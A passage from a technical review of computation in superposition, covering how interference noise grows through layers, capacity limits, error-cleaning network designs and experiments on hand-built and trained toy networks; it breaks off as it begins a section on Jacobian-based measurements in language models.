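Without filtering, an inactive circuit would still pass error to the next layer. Its activations are zero, but its weights are still part of the network, and they go on reading its copies and writing the result to the next layer. If all T circuits contain an error of mean square ε², a reading in the next layer picks up (d/D)ε² from each of them, or (Td/D)ε² in total. The perturbation gain χ is therefore about Td/D, the number of circuit neurons per network neuron, which is above 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network has per layer. In the example,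 squared error grows by a factor of 2.2 per layer and the error itself by √(Td/D), about 1.5. Growth would be somewhat faster if the formula included the error that a circuit carries forward from its own previous layer. At a factor of 1.5, an error of 0.063 in layer 1 would be larger than the signal by layer 8.

The ReLU blocks most of this growth. A network neuron that serves only inactive circuits receives only their errors, which by the third assumption are too small to switch it on, so its output is exactly zero. The single active circuit in the example uses 24 of the 1,000 neurons, so errors can pass through only 2.4% of the layer.

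In those 24 neurons, however, the ReLU doesn't filter out errors, because it acts on a neuron's total input rather than on each circuit's share of it. Once the active circuit has brought that input above zero, an error from an inactive circuit raises or lowers the neuron's output.

We can follow the noise through the first two layers. In layer 1, the active circuit leaks into its 80 neighbours, each of which reads 1/6 instead of zero. Each neighbour then passes its error on to its own copies in layer 2. After the reshuffle, on average 11.5 of the 80 again share neurons with the active circuit. Each of these disturbs one of the active circuit's six copies by 1/6, which changes the average by 1/36. With random signs, the 11.5 contributions add up to √11.5/36, or 0.094. The general formula is

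√(zd/D) × √(Td/D) = √(zTd²/D²),

where the first factor is the leak into inactive circuits and the second is the return.

With the same numbers, the error would be larger without the other precautions. Without the reshuffle, all 80 neighbours would feed back into the active circuit and the error would be about 0.25. If the circuits had similar weights, the 11.5 contributions would all have the same sign and the error would be 0.32.

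The inactive circuits don't get any noisier after layer 1. At each layer the ReLU clears nearly all of their old errors, and the active circuits leak new ones of about the same size into them. The active circuits have no such protection, because a filter that removed their errors would also remove small changes in the values they are computing. If each one passes on its existing error unchanged, it gains another zTd²/D² of squared error at every layer from the second onward. In layer l, the error in an active circuit is then

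√((l − 1)zTd²/D²).

This is the earlier sum for fresh noise with χ = 1. The unfiltered column in the table multiplies the first leak by √(Td/D) at each layer.

| Layer | Error without filtering | Error in inactive circuits | Error in the active circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

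Filtering makes little difference in the first three layers but a very large difference by the tenth. If the assumptions continued to hold, the error in the active circuit would not reach the size of the signal until layer 114.

Interference can also wrongly switch a ReLU on or off. The calculation can safely ignore this because the resulting error is smaller than the disturbance that caused it, and the other two terms already include that disturbance in full.

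### Conditions for the slow growth

The square-root law requires that active circuits do not amplify their own errors. *Circuits in Superposition 2* didn't list this assumption, and *Rotations in superposition* later added it as one that had always been necessary. Suppose each active circuit multiplied its squared error by 1.5 at every layer. The error in layer 10 would then be 0.82 instead of 0.28, and it would keep growing exponentially. Sharing neurons with other circuits creates the interference, but the amplification comes from the circuit itself, which would amplify errors even in a network of its own.

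*Ping pong computation in superposition* expresses doubt about designs that allow any noise between layers, because neural networks can greatly amplify small changes. Formulas that describe only how errors scale may therefore hide very large constants. The post offers a design with zero error, but it only covers the case where exactly one circuit is active.

The filter for inactive circuits also has to work in every circuit, not just on average. The number of copies, S, therefore matters here, even though it cancelled out of the typical error. One active circuit can change an inactive circuit's reading by at most 1/S, and z active circuits can change it by at most z/S. With six copies, the limit is 0.17 for one active circuit and 0.33 for two. If the inactive circuits can only remove errors below 0.25, the filter is safe for one active circuit but not for two. On a typical input, about a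 dozen inactive circuits will share neurons with both active ones, so the unsafe case is common. In the numerical test, errors grew faster than predicted once noise began to switch on idle neurons.

More copies would make the limit z/S smaller, but there isn't room for many more. By the pair-counting argument, 557 circuits in blocks of 250 neurons can have at most 11 copies each. Eleven copies would be enough for two active circuits (z/S = 0.18) but just too few for three (0.27).

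Unlucky inputs also produce larger errors in the active circuits. *Circuits in Superposition 2* treats these errors as draws from a normal distribution, one for each active circuit on each possible input. This is reasonable because each error is a sum of many small contributions. The example has 557 possible choices of active circuit, and the largest of 557 draws is roughly three standard deviations, so one of the circuits would have an error of about 0.3 in layer 2 and 0.6 in layer 5.

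How much error a circuit can tolerate depends on what it computes. *Some costs of superposition* estimates the number of values a network can distinguish as the largest activation divided by the noise. An error of 0.19 therefore leaves about five levels between 0 and 1, which is enough for a yes-or-no property but too few for a circuit that has to pass on a precise number.

### Capacity for storage and for computation

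For the typical error to stay below the signal, zTd²/D² has to be small. Requiring the same for every circuit on every input adds another factor of z and a logarithm. The largest number of circuits is then about

D²/(z²d²),

apart from logarithmic factors. In the example this comes to 62,500. But with that many circuits, the typical error in layer 2 would already be as large as the signal, and to keep it at 0.1 the network could hold only 625. The formula is useful for seeing how capacity scales with width, but it greatly overstates how many circuits a network of a given size can run reliably.

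The limit T < D²/d² means that the circuits can't have more weights in total than the large network, since each layer of the network has D² weights and the circuits together have Td² weights per layer. *Circuits in Superposition* had reached essentially the same limit, despite its mistake about later layers. Both posts also support the limit with an argument from information theory. The network's weights have to specify what every circuit does, and they can hold only a limited amount of information. So although a network can store more features than it has dimensions, it can't carry out more independent operations than it has parameters.

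Storage has a far higher limit. If the network only has to hold the circuits' values in one layer, without computing anything from them, *Circuits in Superposition 2* puts the maximum at about

(1/d)e^(D/(8zd)).

That is roughly 9 trillion circuits in the example. Doubling the width to 2,000 would multiply the capacity for computation by 4 and the capacity for storage by about 40 trillion.

The storage formula comes from *Some costs of superposition*. Readers objected to the derivation there because it used a bound on the largest overlap between any two directions as if it were the typical overlap, which is smaller. The formula still holds, because the work of Li and colleagues gives the same result by a sounder derivation. Their width for a threshold of one half is 8k ln m. Substituting k = zd and m = Td and solving for T gives the formula above.

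The two capacities differ because of the inactive circuits. An inactive feature adds nothing to the interference in storage, so the number of stored features enters only through a logarithm. During computation, however, the weights of every inactive circuit can pick up noise and write it back, so the squared error grows in proportion to T.

Li and colleagues also give an intermediate case, in which a single layer computes from stored features but doesn't have to compress its answers into a small layer. The layer has to determine, for every pair of features, whether both are active. A million features form about half a trillion pairs. If 50 features are active, the paper's leading-order formula implies that a layer with the best weights and threshold needs a width of roughly 9,300 to get every pair right on almost all inputs. But in this setup each pair has its own output neuron. A deep network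 has to fit its answers into a layer no wider than the one before, which is much harder than reading them out once.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* analyses one particular design, so its limit alone doesn't rule out a better one. The parameter argument is more general. For certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, Adler and Shavit (2024), as reviewed by Shi and colleagues, also proved that a fixed-depth network able to compute any task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the outputs. Other designs have lower limits. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the limit for a scheme by Hänni and colleagues scales as D^(3/2), because its error correction can tolerate only a certain amount of noise.

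### From the calculation to real networks

If trained networks use anything like this design, each circuit should occupy only a small share of the neurons in a layer, since every neuron that passes a circuit's signal also passes noise. Preliminary experiments in *Circuits in Superposition 2* give this some support. Toy networks with a single layer of computation learned such sparse connections when their inputs contained noise, as inputs to a later layer of a deep network would, but not when their inputs were clean.

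A network can block noise with neurons that are on as well as neurons that are off. For example, the combination ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, where both neurons are off, and flat above 1, where both are on, so small errors disappear in either region. The share of active neurons is therefore weak evidence of whether a network suppresses interference in this way. About 20% of the neurons in the ReLU-like layers of the language model GPT-2 are active at a time, compared with 2.4% in the example, but this difference does not by itself contradict the prediction.

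The lack of a residual stream is a bigger difference. In this design, an error in an inactive circuit disappears unless an open neuron passes it on, whereas a residual stream would carry it forward. The earlier post included a residual stream, and its noise grew too fast. *Circuits in Superposition 2* states that its results extend to residual networks if the circuits are embedded differently, but it doesn't work out the errors for that case, so the √(l − 1) law may not apply unchanged to transformers.

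Neither post calculates what normalization or attention would do to the noise. Normalization can't separate signal from error, but it could keep activations at a predictable size, which would help a fixed threshold work. Attention looks more promising as a filter. It uses a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1, and a token whose score is well below the highest gets a weight close to zero. Small errors in low scores would have almost no effect, but an error that changed which token had the highest score could have a large effect.

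It is also uncertain whether real networks contain many independent circuits of this kind. *Circuits in Superposition* notes that real data may not be sparse in the way that would make such circuits worth learning, and that circuits that are often active together might need a different arrangement. The design also doesn't require a circuit to represent features linearly, as directions, within its own few dimensions. The circuits occupy separate groups of dimensions and only a few are active at once, which is enough to limit the interference between them.

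## Network designs that remove the error between layers

In the shared-circuit design, the active circuits kept their errors because a filter strong enough to remove them would also have removed small changes in the circuits' values. A yes-or-no feature should only ever be 0 or 1, so a value of 0.9 must be a 1 with some error, and a filter can round it back to 1 without losing information. Adler and Shavit (2024) use this in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* to design networks of any depth in which no error carries over from one layer to the next.

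### Restoring yes-or-no values exactly

The cleaning step takes two ReLUs in a row:

y = ReLU(x − 1/4), x′ = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

If x is at most 1/4, then y is 0 and x′ is exactly 0. If x is at least 3/4, then y is at least 1/2 and x′ is exactly 1. In between, x′ rises linearly with slope 2, so 0.6 becomes 0.7. The perturbation gain χ is therefore 0 outside the middle band and 4 inside it. As long as the noise from each layer stays below 1/4, depth adds no error.

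The toy models also filtered their readings, but they needed an output neuron for every feature. Adler and Shavit instead apply the threshold to the D neurons of the compressed layer, which works because those neurons are also either on or off. Each feature is assigned a random set of roughly log m neurons and switches them all on when it is active. A feature's reading is the average over its set. This is 1 if the feature is active, and otherwise equals the small fraction of its set that overlaps with the active features' sets.

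In the simplest task, a layer only has to reorder the features. It reads each feature and writes the reading to the neuron set of the feature's new position. Computing the readings as a separate step would take m neurons. But reading and writing are both linear, so the designer can multiply their two matrices in advance into one D × D matrix, and the running network never computes the m readings.

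Each neuron then picks up noise from all the inactive features that write to it. If every feature uses s neurons and two features are active, a neuron collects about ms/D readings, and each inactive reading averages 2s/D. The average noise is

2ms²/D².

With a million features and s = 20, keeping the average noise below 1/4 requires a width of about 57,000. Some neurons will have far more noise than average, so a working network would have to be even wider. At a width of 4,000, the average noise would be 50, which would make the threshold useless.

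To compute logical ANDs of two features, the network assigns each output a random set of neurons, and both inputs write to that set. With a bias of −1, these neurons are 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Different outputs' sets overlap by chance, which switches on some wrong neurons. The network therefore averages over each set and writes the results to new sets, which spreads the errors thinly enough for the threshold to remove them.

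An input that appears in many ANDs would cover much of the layer with its sets, so Adler and Shavit handle such inputs separately. With a million outputs, the method above works for inputs that appear in up to about 31 of them (the fourth root of a million). Inputs that appear more often get a reusable code that doesn't depend on the inputs they are paired with. For the most heavily used inputs, an extra neuron shuts down part of the layer whenever two of these inputs are active together.

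### What the cleaning costs

Adler and Shavit prove that a width of order √m′ log m′ is enough to compute m′ such outputs, and that any network of this type needs a width of at least order √(m′ log m′). The lower bound means that a layer of D neurons can compute at most about D²/log D outputs. This is close to the limit for shared circuits in the last section, so removing the error completely only slightly worsens the scaling.

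The lower bound applies the information argument from the last section to a family of tasks, where one architecture must be able to carry out each task with a suitable choice of weights. A million features can be put in 1,000,000! different orders, so specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square layer needs a width of at least 1,500. The bound has the same form if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half. It doesn't give a minimum width for any particular task, and some tasks, such as moving every feature along by one place, can be described in a few words. A trained language model computes one particular function, so the bound applies to what its architecture could learn and not directly to the model.

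For the same reordering task, the lower bound is 1,500 neurons and the construction needs more than 57,000. The two formulas differ only by a factor of √(log m′), but they leave out constants, which account for more of this gap than the logarithms do.

The number of active features is a tighter restriction. The basic construction allows only two. To allow v, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the problem and assign the inputs to copies at random, so that every pair of active inputs shares some copy with no other active inputs. The chance that one random split isolates a given pair is 1/2^(v−1), which is about one in 560 trillion for 50 active features, and the width grows by a factor of about v2^v log m.

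### Pairwise ANDs and correction layers

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it switches on when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons that read both features a and b gives the AND of a and b.

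Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and each reads a given feature with probability 1/10. Then about ten neurons read both a and b, and about one of those ten also reads a third feature c. If a and b are active, all ten neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If a and c are active, only the neuron that reads all three switches on, and the average is 0.1 instead of 0. With 10,000 neurons and the same ten for each pair, this error would fall to about 0.03. (Even random weights make such ANDs readable, which complicates the interpretation of probes.)

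Stacking these layers directly could make the error grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each one. The correction layer reads each feature, writes a pattern of +1s and −1s to that feature's random set of neurons, and rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding function is a staircase built from eight ReLUs. It is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so it removes any error smaller than 1/3.

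The neurons then have exact values, but each feature reading still has an error of about √(k/D) because the sets overlap. This is the same error as for a single layer of random directions. Correction returns the error to this level every time, so it doesn't build up.

This scheme holds fewer than D² features because reading errors add up in each neuron. With few active features, each reading has an error of about 1/√D, and each neuron sums the errors of about m/√D features with random signs. The total is √m/D^(3/4), which must stay below 1/3, so m can be at most about D^(3/2)/9. At a width of 4,000 that is 28,000 features, or fewer if we allow for neurons where the errors happen to cancel less than usual. Although the formula for 0-or-1 codes scales better, an equally rough estimate from it gives only 5,000 features at the same width, because the errors cannot cancel without random signs.

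A network of depth 2L can carry out a logical circuit of depth L by alternating computing layers with correction layers, which only remove error. L can be as large as any fixed power of m. The result excludes a small share of inputs, which shrinks faster than any power of m, and Hänni and colleagues give only a short proof sketch for it. The proof for the correction layer assumes that the number of active features, k, is below the cube root of the width, D, because a neuron shared by three or more active features can go past the end of the staircase. At a width of 4,000, the limit is 15 active features.

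### The width a reliable layer needs

With a hard threshold, interference causes an error only when it pushes a value across the threshold, and that error is full-sized. How wide must a layer be to make these errors rare?

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) answers this for the single layer of pairwise checks from the last section. The answer depends on λ₁ = √(2 ln k) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)), which are roughly the largest errors, in standard deviations, among the active and inactive readings respectively. For k = 50 active features out of m = 1,000,000, λ₁ is 2.8 and λ₀ is 5.3. These values give the following widths.

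| Requirement | Threshold fixed at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs close to zero | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) = 14,200 | 2k(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² = 9,800 |
| Every output right on almost all inputs | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² = 13,000 | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² = 9,300 |

The rows differ because errors come in bursts. If an absent feature has a reading of 0.6, its sum with each of the 50 active features is about 1.6, and up to 50 false ANDs appear at once. Such inputs can be too rare to affect reliability but still account for most of the average number of errors. In an extreme simulated case, with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴, none of the 4,096 test inputs produced an error, though the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹. Li and colleagues name the two requirements after the shapes that the extreme readings fill. The stricter one is the ball, which is the shape when the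 pairs are independent, and the other is the box, which is the shape when they share features.

The last formula also shows why computing takes more width than reading. The threshold has to lie above the worst false pair, made of the largest active and largest inactive readings, and below the weakest true pair, made of the two smallest active readings. Four extreme errors, three from active features and one from an inactive feature, therefore have to fit into a gap of 1. Reading the features one at a time involves only one error of each kind and needs a width of 3,200. A network that first cleaned every feature and then applied exact ANDs could therefore be about a third as wide, but it would need a million neurons to hold the cleaned features.

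Like the earlier formula for the largest false reading, these estimates are too high at this size, and using the matching normal quantiles lowers the width from 9,300 to about 6,000. But a layer of width 6,000 would be at the midpoint of the transition and still fail on most inputs. In simulations by Li and colleagues with 64 to 1,024 active features, layers at the midpoint got every output right on only 14% to 16% of inputs. With 1,024 active features, layers 1.35 times as wide as the midpoint got every output right on 97% of inputs.

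A failure rate of 3% is low for one layer but not for a deep network. If each layer fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in L layers is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With p = 2.7%, the exact figure from that simulation, this comes to 49% for 24 layers. To keep the total at 1%, each layer can fail on only one input in 2,400. The total is lower if layers tend to fail on the same inputs, and it can never exceed Lp. A failure here means any wrong output anywhere, and many of these might not affect the final answer.

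A little more width makes failures much rarer. With the threshold at 3/2, the chance that a pair with one active feature gives a false AND falls roughly as e^(−D/16k). For k = 50, every 1,840 extra dimensions cut that chance by a factor of ten. Keeping the expected number of errors over 24 layers within the limit set for one layer takes another 16k ln 24, or about 2,500 dimensions, on top of the 14,200. The extra width grows only with the logarithm of depth, so networks doing yes-or-no computation can be very deep with modest added width.

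The results also have to fit into the next layer. Fifty active features make 1,225 active pairs, out of half a trillion possible pairs. Storing them would take about 150,000 dimensions by the same formula that gives 3,200 for the original features, so a deep network can pass on only a small selection of the ANDs.

### Designs with no error at all

The zero-error design from the last section instead prevents noise by construction. It splits a layer of D neurons into D/d blocks, each large enough for one circuit, and identifies each circuit by a pair of blocks, i and j. The circuit's values start in block i, move to block j in the next layer, and keep alternating between the two. Extra neurons carry the labels of the two blocks and apply a large negative bias to every block except the one that should receive the values. All other neurons are exactly zero, so they cannot interfere with the circuit's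 values.

Each pair of blocks has its own weights, so the network holds (D/d)² circuits, which is exactly the limit that the noisy design could approach only in theory. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, that is 62,500 circuits, compared with 557 in the noisy design. The labels add about 260 neurons, and loading and unloading the values takes two extra layers. The scheme worked for a single step in a test with 16,384 random circuits of width 8. Testing one step is enough because the output has the same format as the input.

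This design gives actual numbers, while the noisy designs give only scaling laws, and the values inside a circuit can be continuous. Its main limitation is that only one circuit can be active at a time. If two were active, two blocks would be open, and each would receive values from both circuits, some of them through weights that belong to a third. The interference would be as large as the signal. The input must also include the label of the circuit to run, so something else must already have determined which circuit is needed.

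### Continuous values and inputs chosen to interfere

Many properties come in degrees, such as how positive a review is. A value of 0.9 may be correct for such a feature, and rounding it to 1 destroys information. Any filter that maps the range from 0 to 1 onto itself has an average slope of 1, so if it shrinks errors in one place, it must amplify them in another. The threshold of Adler and Shavit has slope 0 on half of the range and slope 2 on the other half. The staircase of Hänni and colleagues is flat on two thirds of each step and has slope 3 on the rest. If feature values were spread evenly over the range, these filters would multiply small squared errors by 2 and 3 on average, respectively. They reduce error only because yes-or-no values stay out of the steep parts.

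A network could round to more than two levels, but going from 2 levels to 256 would require a layer about 65,000 times wider, because the steps would be 255 times smaller and noise shrinks only with the square root of the width. Storing the number as eight binary digits would require at most eight times as many active features, but even adding two numbers would then take several layers of logic. Both papers list the restriction to yes-or-no features as a limitation, and Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that real networks commonly use other kinds.

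For continuous features, a filter can therefore do no more than it did for the shared circuits, where it removed the error from inactive circuits but the error in active ones still grew slowly.

The reliability results also assume that the set of active features is random. Li and colleagues show that a layer of pairwise ANDs that must work for every set of k active features needs a width of order k² log m instead of k log m, because the interference grows with k rather than √k when an adversary chooses the features. The guarantee of Hänni and colleagues covers adversarial inputs only if the weights are random and independent of the input, so it does not cover an attacker who has seen the weights.

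When only two features are active, Adler and Shavit can avoid this problem by testing every possible pair and drawing new random sets if any pair fails. When 50 features out of a million are active, there are more than 10²³⁵ combinations, which is too many to test. Cleaning between layers gives no protection once an attack pushes a neuron past the threshold. If the attack raises a neuron from 0 to 0.8, the cleaning step rounds it up to exactly 1, and later layers process it like any other active neuron.

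## Tests in hand-built and trained toy networks

The calculation for shared circuits assumes that errors stay too small to switch on idle neurons. *Rotations in superposition* tested this assumption by running such a network with hand-set weights. Other researchers have trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons, to see whether training produces anything like the designs in the last two sections.

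### Running 557 circuits in one network

The test network is the one from the earlier example, with 1,000 neurons per layer, 557 circuits of width 4 and six copies of each circuit neuron. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional unit vector five times by the same angle, which is chosen at random for each circuit. Rotation doesn't change the size of an error, so any growth in the errors must come from the circuits sharing neurons.

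To filter out errors while it is idle, each circuit also carries the on/off value mentioned earlier, α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if not. Two of its four neurons turn the arrow x:

x′ = ReLU(Rx + 2α − 1) − α,

where R is the rotation, and the ReLU and the additions apply to each coordinate. If α is 1, the ReLU receives Rx + 1, which is never negative for an arrow of length 1, so x′ is exactly Rx. If α is 0, the ReLU receives Rx − 1 and outputs zero unless the error in x is larger than 1.

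The other two neurons pass on the on/off value:

α′ = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

Adler and Shavit's cleaning step uses the same step function. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would also send 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it would double any error in an active circuit at each layer, so an error of 0.05 would reach 0.8 after four layers.

These on/off neurons have the same weights in all 557 circuits, which violated the original assumption of uncorrelated weights. The construction therefore had to split each circuit's weights into an average shared by all circuits and a remainder. It embeds the average with small negative weights between neurons that no circuit connects, so that its interference averages to zero.

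The test ran the network once for each possible active circuit, and 55,700 times each for random pairs and triples. A squared error of 1 is a natural baseline because it is no better than always guessing an arrow of length zero. The last column of the table comes from putting the test's values into a refined version of the earlier error formula.

| Active circuits | Rotations for which the average circuit beat the baseline | Rotations for which every circuit beat it | Predicted squared error at the fifth rotation |
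|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.91 |

The predicted squared error jumps when a second circuit is active because active circuits disturb one another through their on/off signals as well as their arrows, and the squared size of the on/off signals is eight times that of the arrows. The formula still predicts that the average circuit beats the baseline at all five rotations in every row. With one active circuit, the actual squared error at the fifth rotation was at least 30 times the predicted value.

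### How the noise ran away

The formula predicts that squared error grows linearly with depth. It fitted the first layer well with one active circuit, but by the third layer, errors in the more crowded networks were clearly growing faster than predicted.

The extra growth came from neurons that should have stayed off. One active circuit should switch on 24 of the 1,000 neurons, and noise should pass only through those. But each neuron serves about 13 circuits and receives the sum of their errors, so several errors that are each below the threshold can together switch it on. The neuron then adds noise to all the circuits that use it, which switches on more neurons and lets in more noise. The post calls this a "seizure". It seems to start in the on/off neurons of inactive circuits, where the predictions failed earliest, and spread from there. The on/off values of active circuits stayed almost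 free of error in the early layers, as predicted, and became noisy only after the rest of the network had.

So the perturbation gain χ in this network varies with the noise level. Below the threshold, the layers remove nearly all the error in inactive circuits. Above it, the gain depends on how many neurons the noise has already switched on, and it rises as the noise spreads. This rise would not appear in measurements made with small perturbations.

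The predictions match the tests when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004, but here it is 0.0089. At a width of 1,000, the limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if every circuit had its own neurons. The formula is therefore reliable at this width only when superposition isn't needed. Within the limit, sharing neurons lets a network run more circuits only when D/d is above 250. If the same limit held for a network of 10,000 neurons per layer, it could run 25,000 circuits of width 4, ten times as many as without sharing. The experimenters also expect larger networks to avoid the false activations, but they couldn't run networks of that size on a laptop.

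One repair they considered was adding layers that only clean up noise. These would probably keep the circuits working for longer, but wouldn't make room for many more of them. They could restore the on/off values, but could restore the arrows only if the arrows were limited to a fixed set of angles. The other repair was to store at the start which circuits are active and copy this from layer to layer. That works when the active circuits never change, as in this test, but in a real network the choice of later circuits probably depends on what the earlier ones compute.

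The experimenters suspect that real models avoid the problem by having few independent circuits. When one of them split the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent parts, very early results rarely showed more parts than a layer has neurons. That seems low given how many facts a language model can recite, and they offer two speculative explanations. Recalling a fact may take only one or two steps, which leaves little depth for errors to build up. Different facts may also use the same neurons. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the two lookups can share neurons. If real models do have few independent circuits, T and the noise from idle circuits are both far below their theoretical limits.

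### The dispute over compressed computation

Building a network by hand can show whether a design works, but not whether training would find it. The best-known attempt to find one through training is the *compressed computation* model of Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The model has 100 input features, usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and must output x + ReLU(x) for each of them with only 50 ReLU neurons. A residual connection supplies the x, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

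The obvious solution is to compute 50 features perfectly and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average over all 100 features is 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all features alike, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The model first places the features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and these directions are not exactly at right angles. The residual connection therefore returns each feature with a little of the others mixed in (the overlaps are about 0.03), and the neurons have to cancel this interference as well. Their actual target is

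y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. When they replaced M with random numbers, the loss fell as the size of these numbers increased to about 0.03, then rose. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level. This rules out that mixing merely helps training find a solution that would work without it.

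The extra job lowers the loss, plausibly because it makes the target uneven across directions. For inputs spread evenly around zero, the linear part of ReLU(x) is x/2, which is equally large in all 100 directions. Adding Mx makes the target larger along some directions and smaller along others, so 50 neurons can fit the 50 large directions and lose little by neglecting the rest. The trained weights are consistent with this explanation, since they lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space where M is positive. But a solution that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M did not achieve a loss as low as the trained network's, so the mechanism is only partly understood. Shi and colleagues also point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

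### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and the mixing with it, and trained on the average fourth power of the error instead of the usual average square. Missing a feature by 1 adds as much loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 under squared error, but as much as ten thousand under the fourth power, so getting every feature slightly wrong gives a lower loss than ignoring half of them.

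With squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the loss was 28 times lower than that of the naive solution. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the five higher powers tested, from 2.5 to 8, with little variation between runs.

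The trained network works by having each feature switch on its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons made the second feature the strongest output in every case tested. A network given the same sets and only three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss. The learned sets don't seem to be special, because hand-designed sets did as well, provided they overlapped as little as possible.

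This is close to the hand-built design, where each circuit neuron has six copies and each network neuron serves about 13 circuits. The numbers probably match so closely by coincidence, since the networks differ in size and task. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) also found sparse codes of this kind, in a one-layer network that only had to report which inputs were active. *Computation in Superposition*, a post on recognizing valid pairs of first and last names, also found that a trained network partly used the mechanism of a hand-built one.

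*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports the same effect of the loss in a much larger set of experiments, with 400 small trained networks. At a width of 200, a linear readout with a threshold could detect even the worst-placed feature with eight features active if the network was trained on fourth-power error, but with only one active if it was trained on squared error. With random directions, the readout worked with six active, so most of this ability comes from having any well-spread code, and training on fourth-power error added the last two.

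So the original model probably did not compute in superposition, but a network with the same number of neurons can learn to do so under a different loss. Neither result shows whether errors build up with depth, because the network receives every feature without noise and uses its neurons only once, so it never computes on its own noisy output.

The outputs are 0.81 of their correct size, because shrinking them also shrinks the leakage into inactive features. This suggests that a deeper version would have trouble, since ten such layers in a row would reduce the signal to 12% of its original size. Later layers could scale it back up, but that would also enlarge the leakage. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether a trained network with several layers would develop the correction layers that Hänni and colleagues proposed.

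### Learned ANDs and noisy inputs

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of yes-or-no inputs, a task that Hänni and colleagues had studied in theory. In the main setting, three of the 100 inputs are active, and a linear readout must produce all 4,950 ANDs from a layer of 1,000 neurons.

The theoretical design is sparse, with each neuron reading only a few inputs, whereas every neuron in the trained network read every input. Each weight was about 0.1 or about −0.25, in a seemingly random pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, each group's outputs are as follows.

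| Weights on the two inputs | Neither active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Positive, negative | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the first and last rows, subtract the middle two and multiply by 4, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. We can get the AND of any other pair from the same neurons by grouping them differently.

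The other active inputs add noise to each neuron, with a standard deviation of about 0.26 by Newgas's formula. This is as large as the strongest output in the table, so the readout works only because it averages over hundreds of neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of each answer is of order k²/D, compared with roughly k/√D for the sparse design, so the dense circuit is more accurate when few inputs are active. Training also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Training produced the dense circuit even when the layer was wide enough to give every AND its own neuron. With ten or more active inputs, it began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

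The network may not have learned all of this pattern, because a similar one appeared when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor.

This circuit would be a poor building block for a deep network. Its answers, like those of the single-layer pairwise checks discussed earlier, don't have to fit back into a narrow layer. If its inputs were noisy, every neuron would pass noise to every answer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* argues that a network that has to contain noise over several layers should instead use a small share of its neurons for each circuit.

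The preliminary experiments mentioned earlier give this only weak support. Adding noise to the inputs of a single layer led to such sparse connections, but the post gives no numbers. The experimenter also doubts the choice of squared error as the loss, because it doesn't penalize placing two circuits on the same neurons.

Noise can't be the only cause of sparse connections, because the network trained on the fourth power learned them from clean inputs. Added noise also reproduces only part of what happens in a deep network, because the experimenter fixes its size regardless of what the layer does. In the rotation test, the noise in each layer depended on how many neurons earlier noise had switched on, and a single layer cannot reproduce that feedback.

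## Measured growth of small perturbations in trained language models

Trained language models have enough layers to study how noise from one layer affects the next. They are also differentiable, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each layer stretches or shrinks a very small perturbation.

### Growth in one layer and in the whole stack

The calculation starts from a layer's *Jacobian* J, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. A small perturbation u to the input changes the output by Ju, and the chain rule gives the change after L layers as J_L…J₂J₁u. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* is the average logarithmic growth per layer:

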